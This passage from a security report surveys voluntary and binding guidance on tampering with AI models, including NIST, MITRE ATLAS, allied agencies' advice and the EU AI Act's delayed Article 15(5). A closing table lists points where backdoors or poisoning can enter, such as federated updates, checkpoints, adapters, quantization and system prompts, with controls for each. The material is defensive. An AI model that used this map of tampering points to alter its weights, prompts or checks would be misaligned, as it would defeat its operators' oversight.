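Most official guidance on model tampering is voluntary. *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, an article by the security company AISLE, notes that both OWASP's top ten risks for language model applications and NIST's taxonomy of attacks cover backdoored models. The current NIST taxonomy, published in March 2025, defines attacks and discusses the limits of defenses but sets no requirements. NIST's Special Publication 800-218A, from July 2024, is more practical. It recommends that developers protect weights and configuration from unauthorized changes and check the integrity of training data.

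MITRE ATLAS is a public catalog of attack techniques against AI systems, maintained by the US nonprofit MITRE. It has no legal force. Its recommended measures include signing code, verifying model files, restricting access to stored models and testing models for backdoors.

Security agencies in the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued *Deploying AI Systems Securely* in April 2024. It advises operators to verify model files with digests and signatures, evaluate each new version fully before deployment, and consider automatic rollback that allows a human to intervene. In May 2025, most of the same agencies issued *AI Data Security*, which recommends signing datasets and tracking where they came from.

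Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act is legally binding, but only for AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Where appropriate, these systems must include measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" attacks, including data poisoning and the poisoning of pre-trained components. In May 2026, Parliament and the Council agreed to postpone the start date from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for systems in listed uses such as hiring and credit, and from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028 for those built into regulated products. Under the new timetable, no company has to comply with Article 15(5) yet. The article does not specify which tests or controls would be enough.

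### Controls for each point of tampering

| Where tampering occurs | Prevent | Detect | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client's update | Vetted clients, norm clipping, robust aggregation | Screening of individual updates; backdoor tests on the global model | Exclude the client; restore a checkpoint, retrain or use FedRecover |
| Federated server | Separated duties, protected hardware | Clients compare digests; verifiable aggregation | Move to a trusted server and restart from a checkpoint the clients agree on |
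| Stored checkpoint | Restricted write access, signing by the training system | Signature check before each use | Restore an earlier signed checkpoint |
| Supplier's or hub's model | Approved suppliers, pinned digests | Comparison with a known-good copy, trigger scan, behavioral tests | Switch to another source; retrain if none is clean |
| Adapter | List of approved adapters | Weight inspection; tests with the base model attached | Remove it, or rebuild the merged model without it |
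| Conversion and quantization | Trusted tools, recorded inputs | Independent conversion; tests on the quantized file | Convert the clean original again |
| Template, configuration or loading code | Safe file formats, review as code | Comparison with the published version | Replace the altered file and check the machine for malware |
| Parameters in memory | Error correction, separate hardware for each customer | Runtime checks, error counts | Reload from a verified file on a clean machine |
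| System prompt or serving code | Two-person approval that nobody can bypass | Change logs, monitoring of answers and tool calls | Roll back the whole release |
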